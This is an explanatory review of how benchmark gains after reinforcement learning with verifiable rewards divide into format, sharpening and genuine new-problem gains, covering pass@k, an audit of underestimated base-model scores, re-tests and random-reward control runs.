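# Telling format and sampling gains from skill gains after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

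## What can raise a score after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of training language models on tasks, such as mathematics and coding problems, where a computer program can tell whether an answer is correct. The model writes several answers to a question, the program compares each one with a known result or runs it against tests, and the training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name RLVR and used the method as the last stage of its training recipe. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that over one run of such training, a model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

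A rise like that could have several explanations. The model may solve problems that it could not solve before reinforcement learning. It may solve the same problems as before, but on most attempts instead of a few. Or it may have learned to write its answer where the grading program checks for it. The question here is where a measured gain comes from, not whether today's models can reason.

### Sampling, base models and one training step

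A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Yu, 2025, *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*). Because the draw is random, the same model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. A model's success rate on a question is the share of its attempts that would be correct over very many draws. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. On mathematics problems, the model usually writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before the final answer.

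Here, "base model" means the model as it stood before the RLVR run. The term often refers to a model that has only been pretrained on a very large body of text, but here developers may already have applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given example outputs, or distillation, which trains it on the outputs of a stronger model. DeepSeek skipped SFT for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model in the AIME example. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, also studied runs on purely pretrained models for mathematics. For code, they compared trained models with starting points that had already been fine-tuned, because open projects had found RLVR straight after pretraining unstable for code. One of those starting points was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. In such a comparison, anything a model learned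 from a stronger teacher before the run counts as part of the base model's ability rather than as a gain from RLVR.

In each training step, DeepSeek-R1-Zero answered 32 questions 16 times each. For mathematics, it had to give its final answer in a set form, such as inside the typesetting command \boxed{}, so that a simple rule could find and check it. Correct answers received an accuracy reward, and answers that enclosed their reasoning in the prescribed tags received a format reward of equal weight. Other RLVR runs use only the accuracy reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

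*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm for turning these rewards into an update. GRPO scores each answer against the others sampled for the same question by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets about +3.87. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with positive values and lowers it for those in answers with negative values, with a cap on the size of each change and a penalty for moving far from a reference model. PPO, an earlier algorithm, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group average. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO runs often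 draw many answers per question because an answer's value depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

RLVR can teach a format even without a format reward, because every token in an answer receives the same value. When a boxed answer is correct, the update reinforces the box along with the reasoning. If an answer is correct but the checking program cannot find it, it gets no reward, and the update makes it less likely, as it does with wrong answers.

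### Answers that become readable

A model's score can rise after reinforcement learning even if its answers don't improve. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about a runner's average speed. The base model ended by stating in ordinary text that the correct answer was B, 5 m/s, and the model trained from it ended with the letter B in a box. Both were right, but the base model is marked wrong if the answer extractor reads only boxes. An answer extractor is a program that finds the final answer in a model's text so that it can be compared with the key. Its extraction rate is the share of a model's outputs in which it finds any answer. The format gain is the part of a score gain that comes from answers becoming readable to the extractor. For some reported gains, Lyu found that most of the increase was format gain.

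Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, write the relation as an identity:

accuracy = extraction rate × accuracy among extracted answers

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. Before training, the extractor finds an answer in 400 outputs, and 300 of those answers are right, so accuracy is 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%. After training, it finds an answer in 800 outputs, and 600 are right, so accuracy is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. The score has doubled, but an extracted answer is no more likely to be correct than before.

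Chang and colleagues call the identity descriptive, not causal, so it does not show that only the format changed. In the example, the explanation for the gain depends on what was in the 600 outputs that the extractor could not read before training. If they stated an answer in prose and three quarters of those answers were right, the base model was already solving 750 questions, and the extra 30 points are no evidence of better answers. But the 600 outputs may have contained no answer. Lyu found one small base model whose outputs almost all ran on until they hit the length limit. If the 600 outputs were like that, the trained model gives 300 correct answers that the base model never gave, and anyone using it would notice the difference. The identity has the same numbers in both cases, so telling them apart takes a second reading of the same outputs, by a different extractor or by a person.

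Real results can be close to the invented ones. Chang and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model to put its answers to school arithmetic problems after four hash signs. RLVR with that format raised the extraction rate from 84.1% to 99.7% and the score from 77.7% to 91.6%, while accuracy among extracted answers stayed at about 92%. Before training, the extractor failed on 150 of the 1,319 responses because there was a currency sign before the number.

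### Correct answers that become more frequent

Reinforcement learning can raise a score through sharpening, which makes correct answers that the base model already produces sometimes more probable. For example, a model that gets a question right on one attempt in ten may get it right on six in ten after training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) shows mathematically that even a very large gain can come from sharpening alone.

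An idealised form of the training maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and β is 0.2. The multiplier for correct answers is then e⁵, or about 148, so the odds of a correct answer go from 1 to 99 to 148 to 99, and the success rate rises from 1% to about 60%. This increase comes entirely from reweighting answers that the base model could already produce. An answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero under any reward.

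Actual training only approximates this solution, because an update made for one question also changes the model's behaviour on others. Still, the calculation undermines the common practice of using the size of a gain on first attempts to judge whether the model could reach the answers before training.

### Questions that become solvable, and how to count attempts

Expansion, the remaining source, means solving questions that the base model does not solve within the same large number of attempts. The definition has to include the number of attempts because a language model gives practically every string of tokens some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce any answer. Yue and colleagues concede that even drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts.

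The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy on a single sampled answer. The measure comes from work on code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

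For a question with success rate p, all k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice nobody knows p. Putting the measured share of correct samples in its place gives a biased estimate, so Chen and colleagues draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute for each question

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over the questions. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k samples out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick k that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the share of possible picks without a single correct answer. With four samples, one of them correct, and k = 2, there are six possible pairs, three of which miss the correct answer, so the estimate is 50%. The naive formula gives 1 − 0.75² = 44%, because it in effect allows the same wrong sample to be picked twice.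 Chen and colleagues used n = 200 and values of k up to 100.

When k is large, pass@k can be high even if a model rarely answers correctly. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Three invented questions show how this affects a comparison before and after training.

| What training did to the question | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@256, before and after |
|---|---|---|
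| Sharpened it | 1% → 60% | 92% → nearly 100% |
| Made it solvable | 0% → 1% | 0% → 92% |
| Nearly lost it | 1% → 0.01% | 92% → 2.5% |

Pass@1 changes almost only for the sharpened question, while pass@256 changes little for that question but a great deal for the other two. Pass@256 measures coverage, the share of questions that a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. *DeepSeekMath* reported an early comparison of this kind, in which reinforcement learning on an instruction-tuned model raised the accuracy of majority votes over several answers but not pass@k. Yue and colleagues later reported that base models overtake their trained versions when k is large.

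Coverage can also mislead. With many attempts at a question whose answer is a small number, faulty reasoning will sometimes produce the right one, though passing a full set of code tests by luck is much harder. Coverage also depends on temperature. For one of the smaller models that Chen and colleagues tested, the best setting was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so using a single setting can favour one end of the curve. A high k hides format gains as well as sharpening, because a base model that boxes its answer only occasionally will still do so somewhere in 256 attempts. Large-k comparisons can therefore provide evidence about expansion, but they cannot show how much of the remaining gain comes from format and how much from sharpening.

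High coverage alone does not make a model useful, because someone still has to pick out the correct answer. A further-tuned version of Codex produced a working program within 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues kept only the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, 44.5% passed. Sharpening is therefore worthwhile wherever no test is available to identify the correct answer.

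### Why "new skill" has no single definition

The argument for expecting only sharpening starts with the training step. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they all get the same accuracy reward, so none is above average and the question provides no signal about how to solve it. Yu argues more generally that sampling will almost surely miss a sufficiently rare kind of solution, while the update strengthens the kinds already found. For a question with a success rate of one in a thousand, 16 attempts have less than a 2% chance of including a correct answer.

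Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that a model can gain the ability to solve a hard problem by getting better at its individual steps, without first solving the problem itself. They consider a five-step problem where the model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem 0.3⁵ of the time, about 0.24%. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, it solves the whole problem 0.7⁵ of the time, about 17%.

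Whether this gain counts as a new skill or as sharpening depends on the threshold used. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if 128 samples contain no success, which by a standard statistical rule puts the success rate below about 2.3%. They treat it as within reach if the success rate is at least 12.5%, enough to expect one success in eight attempts. Their example moves from the first category to the second. But a model with a success rate of 0.24% has about a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 1,024. A researcher who took 1,024 samples would probably have found the problem solvable before training and recorded the change as sharpening.

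Li and Liu say that post-training creates a capability when it changes what the model can practically produce, which they acknowledge depends on the base model, the sampling method, the signal used to judge answers and the computing budget. They offer no single estimator for it, and experimenters have had to choose their own tests: coverage at some large k, single questions that cross a threshold, kinds of problem absent from training, or artificial tasks built from skills the model demonstrably has. A result under one test does not necessarily hold under another.

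## An audit of seven papers against properly tested base models

Any test of the gain from training needs a score for the base model. If the test setup makes that score too low, the gain looks larger than it is. In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, an audit of the base scores in seven papers that had drawn wide attention on social media. In most of the papers, the base score was well below what other people had measured for the same model. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the base model had in those other tests.

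### The seven papers and their base scores

Most of the seven papers explored how little information a reward can carry and still raise scores. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave rewards at random or for wrong answers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained on a single problem. Three papers used the model's confidence in its own output as the training signal: *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* rewarded agreement among the model's own answers, and *Reinforcing General Reasoners without Verifiers* raised the probability of a reference answer instead of using a program to check the model's answer.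 Large gains from such weak signals are surprising, and low base scores would be a simple explanation.

Chandak and colleagues compared the base accuracy reported in each paper with the figure from the model's developers or from a standardised re-test, without running any models themselves. Where a paper described its settings, they tried to guess what had gone wrong.

The best-documented case is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter Alibaba model with extra pretraining on mathematics, tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Shao and colleagues reported 49.4% for the base model. The audit relied on a re-test by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), who measured 64.3% in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo* report similar scores of 64.8% and 63.6%. Shao and colleagues reported a gain of 29.1 points from training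 with correct answers, which puts the trained model at 78.5%. Measured from 64.3%, that gain is 14.2 points, and their 21.4-point gain from random rewards becomes 6.5 points.

The one-example paper has a similar discrepancy. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail, and its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 72.8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the same base model. Using that baseline would cut the gain from 36.8 points to 21.1.

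For the other five papers, a summary of the audit, Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, lists the suspected faults:

- In *Maximizing Confidence Alone*, the base model had failed to follow the answer format on school arithmetic problems. With the usual boxed format, it scored higher than the trained model.
- *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* tested the base model without worked examples. The developers' own score, with examples, was at least as high as the score after training.
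- In the entropy-minimisation paper and the one on training without verifiers, the suspected fault was a temperature set too low.
- In the self-training paper, the base scores were lower than those measured elsewhere, for no clearly identified reason.

The summary is unreliable on exact settings. It lists the one-example paper's temperature as 0.1, but Wang, Yang and colleagues used 0 on MATH-500 and 0.6 on the small competition sets.

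### How a test setup lowers a base score

Chandak and colleagues name five things a tester can fix without training the model: the prompt, the answer parser, the temperature, the output token limit and the lack of worked examples. A poor choice on any of the five tends to hurt a base model more than a trained one, because RLVR rewards a model for succeeding under the prompt, parser and token limit used in training.

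A purely pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to an unfamiliar prompt with something other than a solution. Shao and colleagues found Qwen2.5-Math-7B so sensitive to its prompt that even an irrelevant one sometimes raised its initial score. A strict parser misses correct answers outside the expected format, and a low token limit cuts the model off before it answers. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely next token and can get stuck in a loop. Qwen's developers advise against that setting for their later Qwen3 models. Few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, shows the model the format and where to stop.

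These causes need different remedies, and it isn't always obvious which one applies. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' tests, only about 60% of the untrained 1.5B model's MATH-500 outputs contained a boxed answer, and most of the rest contained no correct answer in any form. Accuracy was 36.0% when graded by the ordinary program and 35.8% when a second language model looked for a correct answer anywhere in the text. About 40% of the outputs ended in repetition. A more lenient parser would therefore have recovered almost nothing, while a better prompt might have helped.

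They also gave the untrained models worked examples, either the four that Qwen's developers use or the wind-pressure problem with a model-written solution, and compared the results with those of models trained with RLVR on the wind-pressure problem. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500.

| Condition | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average |
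|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no example | 36.0% | 17.6% | 51.0% | 22.4% |
| Untrained, Qwen's four examples | 49.8% | 18.0% | 59.2% | 21.7% |
| Untrained, wind-pressure example | 59.0% | 25.5% | 75.4% | 37.4% |
| After RLVR on the wind-pressure problem | 72.8% | 35.0% | 79.2% | 40.2% |

Putting the problem in the 7B model's prompt raised its MATH-500 score by 24.4 points, compared with 28.2 points from training on it. On three of the six benchmarks, the prompted model did slightly better than the trained one. The 1.5B model gained less from the example, and RLVR stayed almost 14 points ahead. The choice of example also mattered a lot. Qwen's official examples raised the 7B model's MATH-500 score but slightly lowered its average, so a researcher who tried only those would have concluded that few-shot prompting does little.

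Chandak and colleagues concede that it is not entirely fair to compare a trained model tested without examples to a base model tested with them. But they argue that if training has improved reasoning, the trained model should at least beat a baseline that needs no training. Wang, Yang and colleagues point out that an example might also help the model reason, so the recovered points are not necessarily all format gain. Still, the base model could score those points without any change to its weights.

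### Would a better setup lift both models?

One commenter on the audit objected that a higher base score from another laboratory does not by itself show that the gain was smaller. The better setup might add 15 points to every model, including the trained ones, leaving the original difference unchanged. To find out, someone would have to run the base and trained models under the same setup. The commenter also found a score of 49% believable, because Qwen's developers had reported only 55.4% for the base model with four examples.

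The auditors replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH test set of 5,000 problems, not the 500-problem subset. They agreed that all the models should be re-run, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained weights were not public. They also accepted the commenter's milder reading of the audit, that the papers contain too little evidence for readers to be confident in their conclusions, not that the conclusions are false.

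A better test setup may raise base scores more than trained scores. After RLVR on 1,209 problems, all of the 1.5B model's MATH-500 outputs contained a boxed answer, so a setup that helps models follow the format had little left to fix. But trained models' scores can also change when they are re-tested. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) re-tested published RLVR models with the same number of samples, the same checking program and similar prompts. Open-RS3 fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9% on the 2024 AIME, while an Nvidia model rose from 79.3% to 85.7% on AMC 2023, another competition set. Some of the reported figures used different metrics, so Tu and colleagues treat the differences as evidence of sensitivity to the test setup. The differences still make it unsafe to correct only the base score and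 keep the published trained score.

The corrected gains of 14.2 and 21.1 points are therefore estimates that assume the trained scores would not have changed. The audit does show that the base models could score higher without training than the papers reported. Both the base and trained models would need to be re-tested to measure how much of each gain remains.

### Re-testing both models, and the noise in small tests

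Hochlehnert and colleagues ran such re-tests where the weights were public. They first measured how much a model's score varies by chance, running each of nine models (1.5 or 7 billion parameters) 20 times and changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random draws. Scores varied by up to 15 points on the 2024 AIME and up to 13 on AMC 2023.

Much of this comes from the size of the tests. The AIME set has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 1/30, or 3.3 points. On AMC 2023, with 40 questions, it adds 2.5 points, and on MATH-500 only 0.2. If a model solves question i with probability pᵢ, and the attempts are independent, the standard deviation of its score over repeated runs on n questions is

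√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

Suppose a model always solves 5 of the 30 questions, never solves 15, and solves each of the other 10 half the time. Its expected score is 33.3%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. About a third of single runs would differ from the expected score by at least two questions, or 6.7 points, so a paper based on one run of each model could easily report a gain that large by chance. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to 1.7 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests this small.

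Other settings had effects of similar size. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 changed average scores by up to 15 points, and higher temperatures usually gave better peak accuracy. Running the same model on five computing clusters changed its AIME average by up to 8 points. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that saving the untrained 1.5B model at a different numerical precision changed its AMC score from 28.1% to 34.7%.

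For the re-tests, Hochlehnert and colleagues used one software setup, chose the best sampling settings for each model, and averaged ten runs on the AIME and AMC sets and three on the larger sets. The table gives the base model's score followed by the trained model's. The first two trained models started from a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the others started from 7B models that had only been pretrained.

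| RL-trained model | Base model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | 84.9 → 84.2 | 28.7 → 29.7 | 22.3 → 24.7 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | 84.9 → 87.8 | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3 → 76.9 | 20.7 → 22.7 | 8.7 → 10.7 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3 → 79.4 | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 → 83.9 | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 |

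Most of the gains on the distilled 1.5B model disappeared. The Open-RS developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from the starting model. Of the RL runs on this model, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. II-Thought and FastCuRL improved modestly on the 2024 AIME but much less on the 2025 one.

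Gains on the purely pretrained models remained. Oat-Zero gained 15.1 points on MATH-500, far more than the variation between runs, which was about half a point for both models. This is close to the 14.2-point gain that remained in *Spurious Rewards* after correcting the base score, although that was a different training run. But Oat-Zero's gain on the 2024 AIME did not carry over to the 2025 questions, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to older tests. Repeated runs cannot reveal such overfitting because they reuse the same 30 questions.

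Open Reasoner Zero is the most striking exception. Its base model solved nothing on the 2025 AIME in ten runs, while the trained model averaged 15.7%. These results don't establish that training expanded the model's abilities, because a base model with a 1% chance of solving a question would usually fail all ten attempts.

A model can score well below its ability even when every model is tested with the same setup. In these re-tests, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% on MATH-500. Wang, Yang and colleagues measured 3.2% and raised it to 43.6% by training on the wind-pressure problem alone. The model can hardly have learned that much mathematics from one problem, so the two low scores probably missed most of what it could already do.

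### Adapting every model to the test first

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, deal with this by giving every model some practice at the test before comparing scores. Earlier researchers used supervised fine-tuning for this practice, but the resulting scores depend on which examples are used. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on four different sets of 1,000 examples, its MATH-500 accuracy varied by more than 16 points.

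Their own method has two stages, both using GRPO. In the first, the model trains on one problem with a known answer, which introduces it to the format. In the second, it trains on the benchmark's questions without their answers. The model writes 32 responses to each question, and those that agree with the most common answer get the reward. The base model and its trained versions all go through both stages.

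In the original papers' reported scores, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27.07 points. After adaptation, the gap almost vanished, and the base model outscored several of the fine-tuned versions. The pattern also held for a 3B Llama model that already had further training on mathematics. Its reported MATH-500 score was 0.6% before RLVR and 50.0% after. With adaptation, the scores were 40.5% and 46.3%, which reduced the gap from 49.4 points to 5.75. The distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, still consistently outscored its base model.

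Adapting the models on the test questions could have inflated their scores. To check, Wang and Heckel adapted models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves, so memorising particular questions does not explain the result.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. The result supports a narrower claim, because the adaptation is itself reinforcement learning and its second stage does more than teach a format. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads its other attempts over many wrong answers, the majority vote picks the right answer and training makes it more frequent, which is called sharpening. On MATH-500, the second stage alone helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B more than the first stage alone. The shrinking gaps therefore suggest that the original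 RLVR runs added little beyond format and sharpening on these benchmarks, but they don't separate the two effects.

Without the method's first stage, one small model answered appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses on a clinical diagnosis test, because unanimous answers earn the full reward even when they are wrong. Majority voting is also poorly suited to code, because programs that agree may still not work.

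### What a fair base-model score requires

A fair comparison starts by running both models on the same questions, with the same scoring program and the same limits on tokens and attempts. Tu and colleagues ask for accuracy at a range of attempt counts and for at least three seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues' minimum of ten seeds is safer on a 30-question test.

Researchers disagree about whether the prompt and temperature should be identical too. Tu and colleagues want shared sampling settings, so that the effect of a temperature change isn't mistaken for an effect of training. Hochlehnert and colleagues tune the settings for each model, because a temperature that suits one model may handicap another. To test whether training achieved something that better testing could not, the base model needs its own best settings. The tester should choose them on separate questions, since picking the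 best of many prompts on the test itself would inflate the base score.

Wang, Yang and colleagues saved a version of the 1.5B model every 20 training steps, for up to 2,000 steps, and reported the one with the best average on the six test benchmarks. The best of up to 100 noisy scores tends to be too high, and the base model's score had no comparable advantage.

The baseline should also include few-shot prompts with more than one set of examples, because the wind-pressure problem and Qwen's official examples produced such different results. At least one test should postdate the base model's training data. When Tu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each problem's text, it still answered 58% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, but none of the 2025 AIME problems. The AIME is much harder, which explains some of the difference, but a small Llama model answered only 2.8%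 of the same truncated MATH-500 problems correctly. If the base model has partly memorised a test, RLVR can raise the score by making remembered answers more frequent.

Finally, others must be able to repeat the comparison. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release the trained weights and the individual outputs behind each score. With the outputs, anyone can check whether a base model failed because its answer was wrong, cut off or in the wrong place. With the weights, they can also rerun both models under a better setup.

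## Training with random and format-only rewards

A control arm is a second training run that differs from the first only in the factor being tested, which for RLVR is whether the reward depends on correct answers. If a run whose rewards carry no information about correctness achieves much of the same gain, that part of the gain did not require such information. Shao and colleagues recommend these runs as a routine diagnostic, after finding that one popular model improved under every reward they tried.

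### Five rewards for one model

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same mathematics problems under five rewards, keeping the other settings constant.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| True | it matches the key | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | it matches the most common of 64 answers that the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | it matches that most common answer, on problems where the answer is wrong | 24.1 |
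| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format-only | it has something inside a \boxed{} | 13.8 |

These gains are relative to the disputed base score of 49.4%. The format-only gain disappears if the base score is the 64.3% that Chandak and colleagues reported in their audit.

Gao (2026), in *What Does "True Minus Random" Estimate?*, argues that part of the difference between the gains from true and random rewards doesn't depend on the answer key, because the model could get it from its own majority vote. Gao splits the total gain into three steps. In Shao and colleagues' MATH-500 results, random rewards add 21.4 points, majority-vote rewards add another 5.7, and true rewards add the last 2.0, so the answer key accounts for only 2.0 of the 7.7 points between random and true rewards. Gao tested the idea mainly in a simulation where random rewards did almost nothing, but the three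 steps add up to the total gain for any set of runs.

Rewarding correct answers mattered more on newer questions. On the 2024 AIME, true rewards added 15.3 points, while the random, wrong-label and format-only rewards each added about 10. On the 2025 AIME, written after the model's training data ended, true rewards still did clearly better. The other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, or one or two questions at most.

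The answer key also mattered more for other model families. Two OLMo-2 models, whose training data is public, improved substantially only with true rewards. Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the random and wrong-label rewards. Shao and colleagues also tried one-example training on these families and often found no gain, although it worked well on Qwen models.

### What the format-only reward changed

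The format-only reward also changed how the model solved problems, so its 13.8-point gain does not measure format gain alone.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers and predicted the program's output itself, since it had no interpreter to run the code. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Under the format-only, wrong-label and majority-vote rewards, the share of answers with code rose to around 90% within 15 training steps. Under random rewards it rose more slowly, to as much as 95.6%.

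If code and prose answers had each kept their original accuracy, increasing the share of code to 95.6% would have raised the score by 10 points, to about 59.5%. That is roughly half the gain from random rewards. The estimate is crude, because the model may already have been choosing code for the problems where code works best. Tracking individual questions gives a similar result. Averaged over the rewards, questions on which the model switched from prose to code accounted for 58.3% of its gain.

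Two interventions suggest that using code contributed to the gain. Forcing the model, before training, to begin with a sentence saying it would use Python raised its score by 15.0 points. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to answers without Python, training no longer improved the model. Teaching the model to box its answers was therefore not enough to produce the gain, although blocking Python, its better method, could have hidden a smaller gain from formatting.

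Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem and compared it with a control run that rewarded only format. In their main run, training on the one problem added 37.6 points on MATH-500, while the format reward alone added 29.0, about three quarters as much. Averaged over six benchmarks, one-problem training added 18.1 points and the format reward alone added 11.1.

Little of this improvement can have come from answers becoming readable to the extractor, because the untrained model's unboxed outputs contained almost no correct answers. A model that learns to finish its solutions and box the result gives answers that were previously missing. A format-only control removes the gain from these new answers as well as any gain from answers becoming readable, so the remaining 8.6 points are a stricter measure than the gain after correcting for extraction alone.

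### How random rewards can move a score

Random rewards should not, on average, push a model in any direction, because each answer is as likely to get a high reward as a low one and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, so training should still not favour correct answers.

Shao and colleagues suspect that the gains from random rewards come from clipping, GRPO's cap on the size of each change in a token's probability. With a typical setting, an update has no incentive to raise a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value. A token at 1% reaches the cap at 1.2%, but a token at 90% never does, since 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. The cap therefore limits increases for unlikely tokens but not for likely ones. Under random rewards, this could strengthen the model's existing habits, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B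 included code reasoning, a habit that happened to be effective.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues isolated this bias without a language model, using a two-armed bandit, in which a program repeatedly chooses between two options with uncertain rewards. Both options had the same average reward, so there was no reason for the program's preference to change. With GRPO, the program still drifted towards whichever option it was more likely to choose at the start. With REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, it did not.

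When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with random rewards, its performance stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the true gradient more closely than GRPO does. GRPO raised performance with one random seed and lowered it with another. The drop is hard to explain if GRPO's clipping reliably strengthens a useful behavior.

Other results show that models can improve without clipping. When Shao and colleagues disabled it, their main runs did not improve over 650 steps, but repeats with other seeds improved or got worse unpredictably. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports significant gains without clipping, though its rewards depend on format and answer length rather than chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes random-reward gains to the model's strength instead, because a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers that a random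 reward could reinforce.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found large gains in runs where clipping never took effect. In one set of 55 runs, no token's probability moved outside the permitted range during an update. One random-reward run in that set raised an OLMo-2 model's score on arithmetic word problems from 16.0% to 85.5%, but most of the other random-reward runs changed little or got worse.

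Updates from random rewards can cancel on average without cancelling within a single run. A few hundred of them can change a model substantially, and sometimes improve it. Clipping may bias these changes towards behaviour the model already produces often, but results vary so much between seeds that a single random-reward run is weak evidence about the method.

### Had the models seen the test questions?

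Random updates might only bring out answers the model remembers from pretraining. Like Tu and colleagues' test with truncated problems, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found signs that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised part of MATH-500. According to a review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model could complete 54.6% of problems from the first 60% of their text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also introduced RandomCalculation, a program that generates new arithmetic problems. On those problems, correct rewards produced steady gains, but random or inverted rewards did not.

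*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) intervenes on the network's internal activity and traces the retrieval of memorised answers to the middle layers. However, it treats questions that the model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards as leaked. Sharpening produces the same change on questions the model has never seen, so this rule can't separate memory from skill.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several surprising claims about RLVR across different models and tasks, including claims about training on one example and training with inaccurate rewards. Many of these results appeared only where the base model already had high pass@k on the task, a broader condition that doesn't require leaked questions. On harder tasks, the unusual methods taught the model little, while ordinary RLVR still worked. This fits the sharpening account, but high pass@k can come from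 skill or memory, and the study's condition doesn't distinguish between them.

Newly generated problems are a better test of whether gains come from memorization, because a model cannot have memorized answers to questions that did not exist when it was trained. Mao and colleagues generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and held out 200 for testing. Some random-reward runs still improved by more than 60 points, so leaked test questions cannot fully explain the gains.

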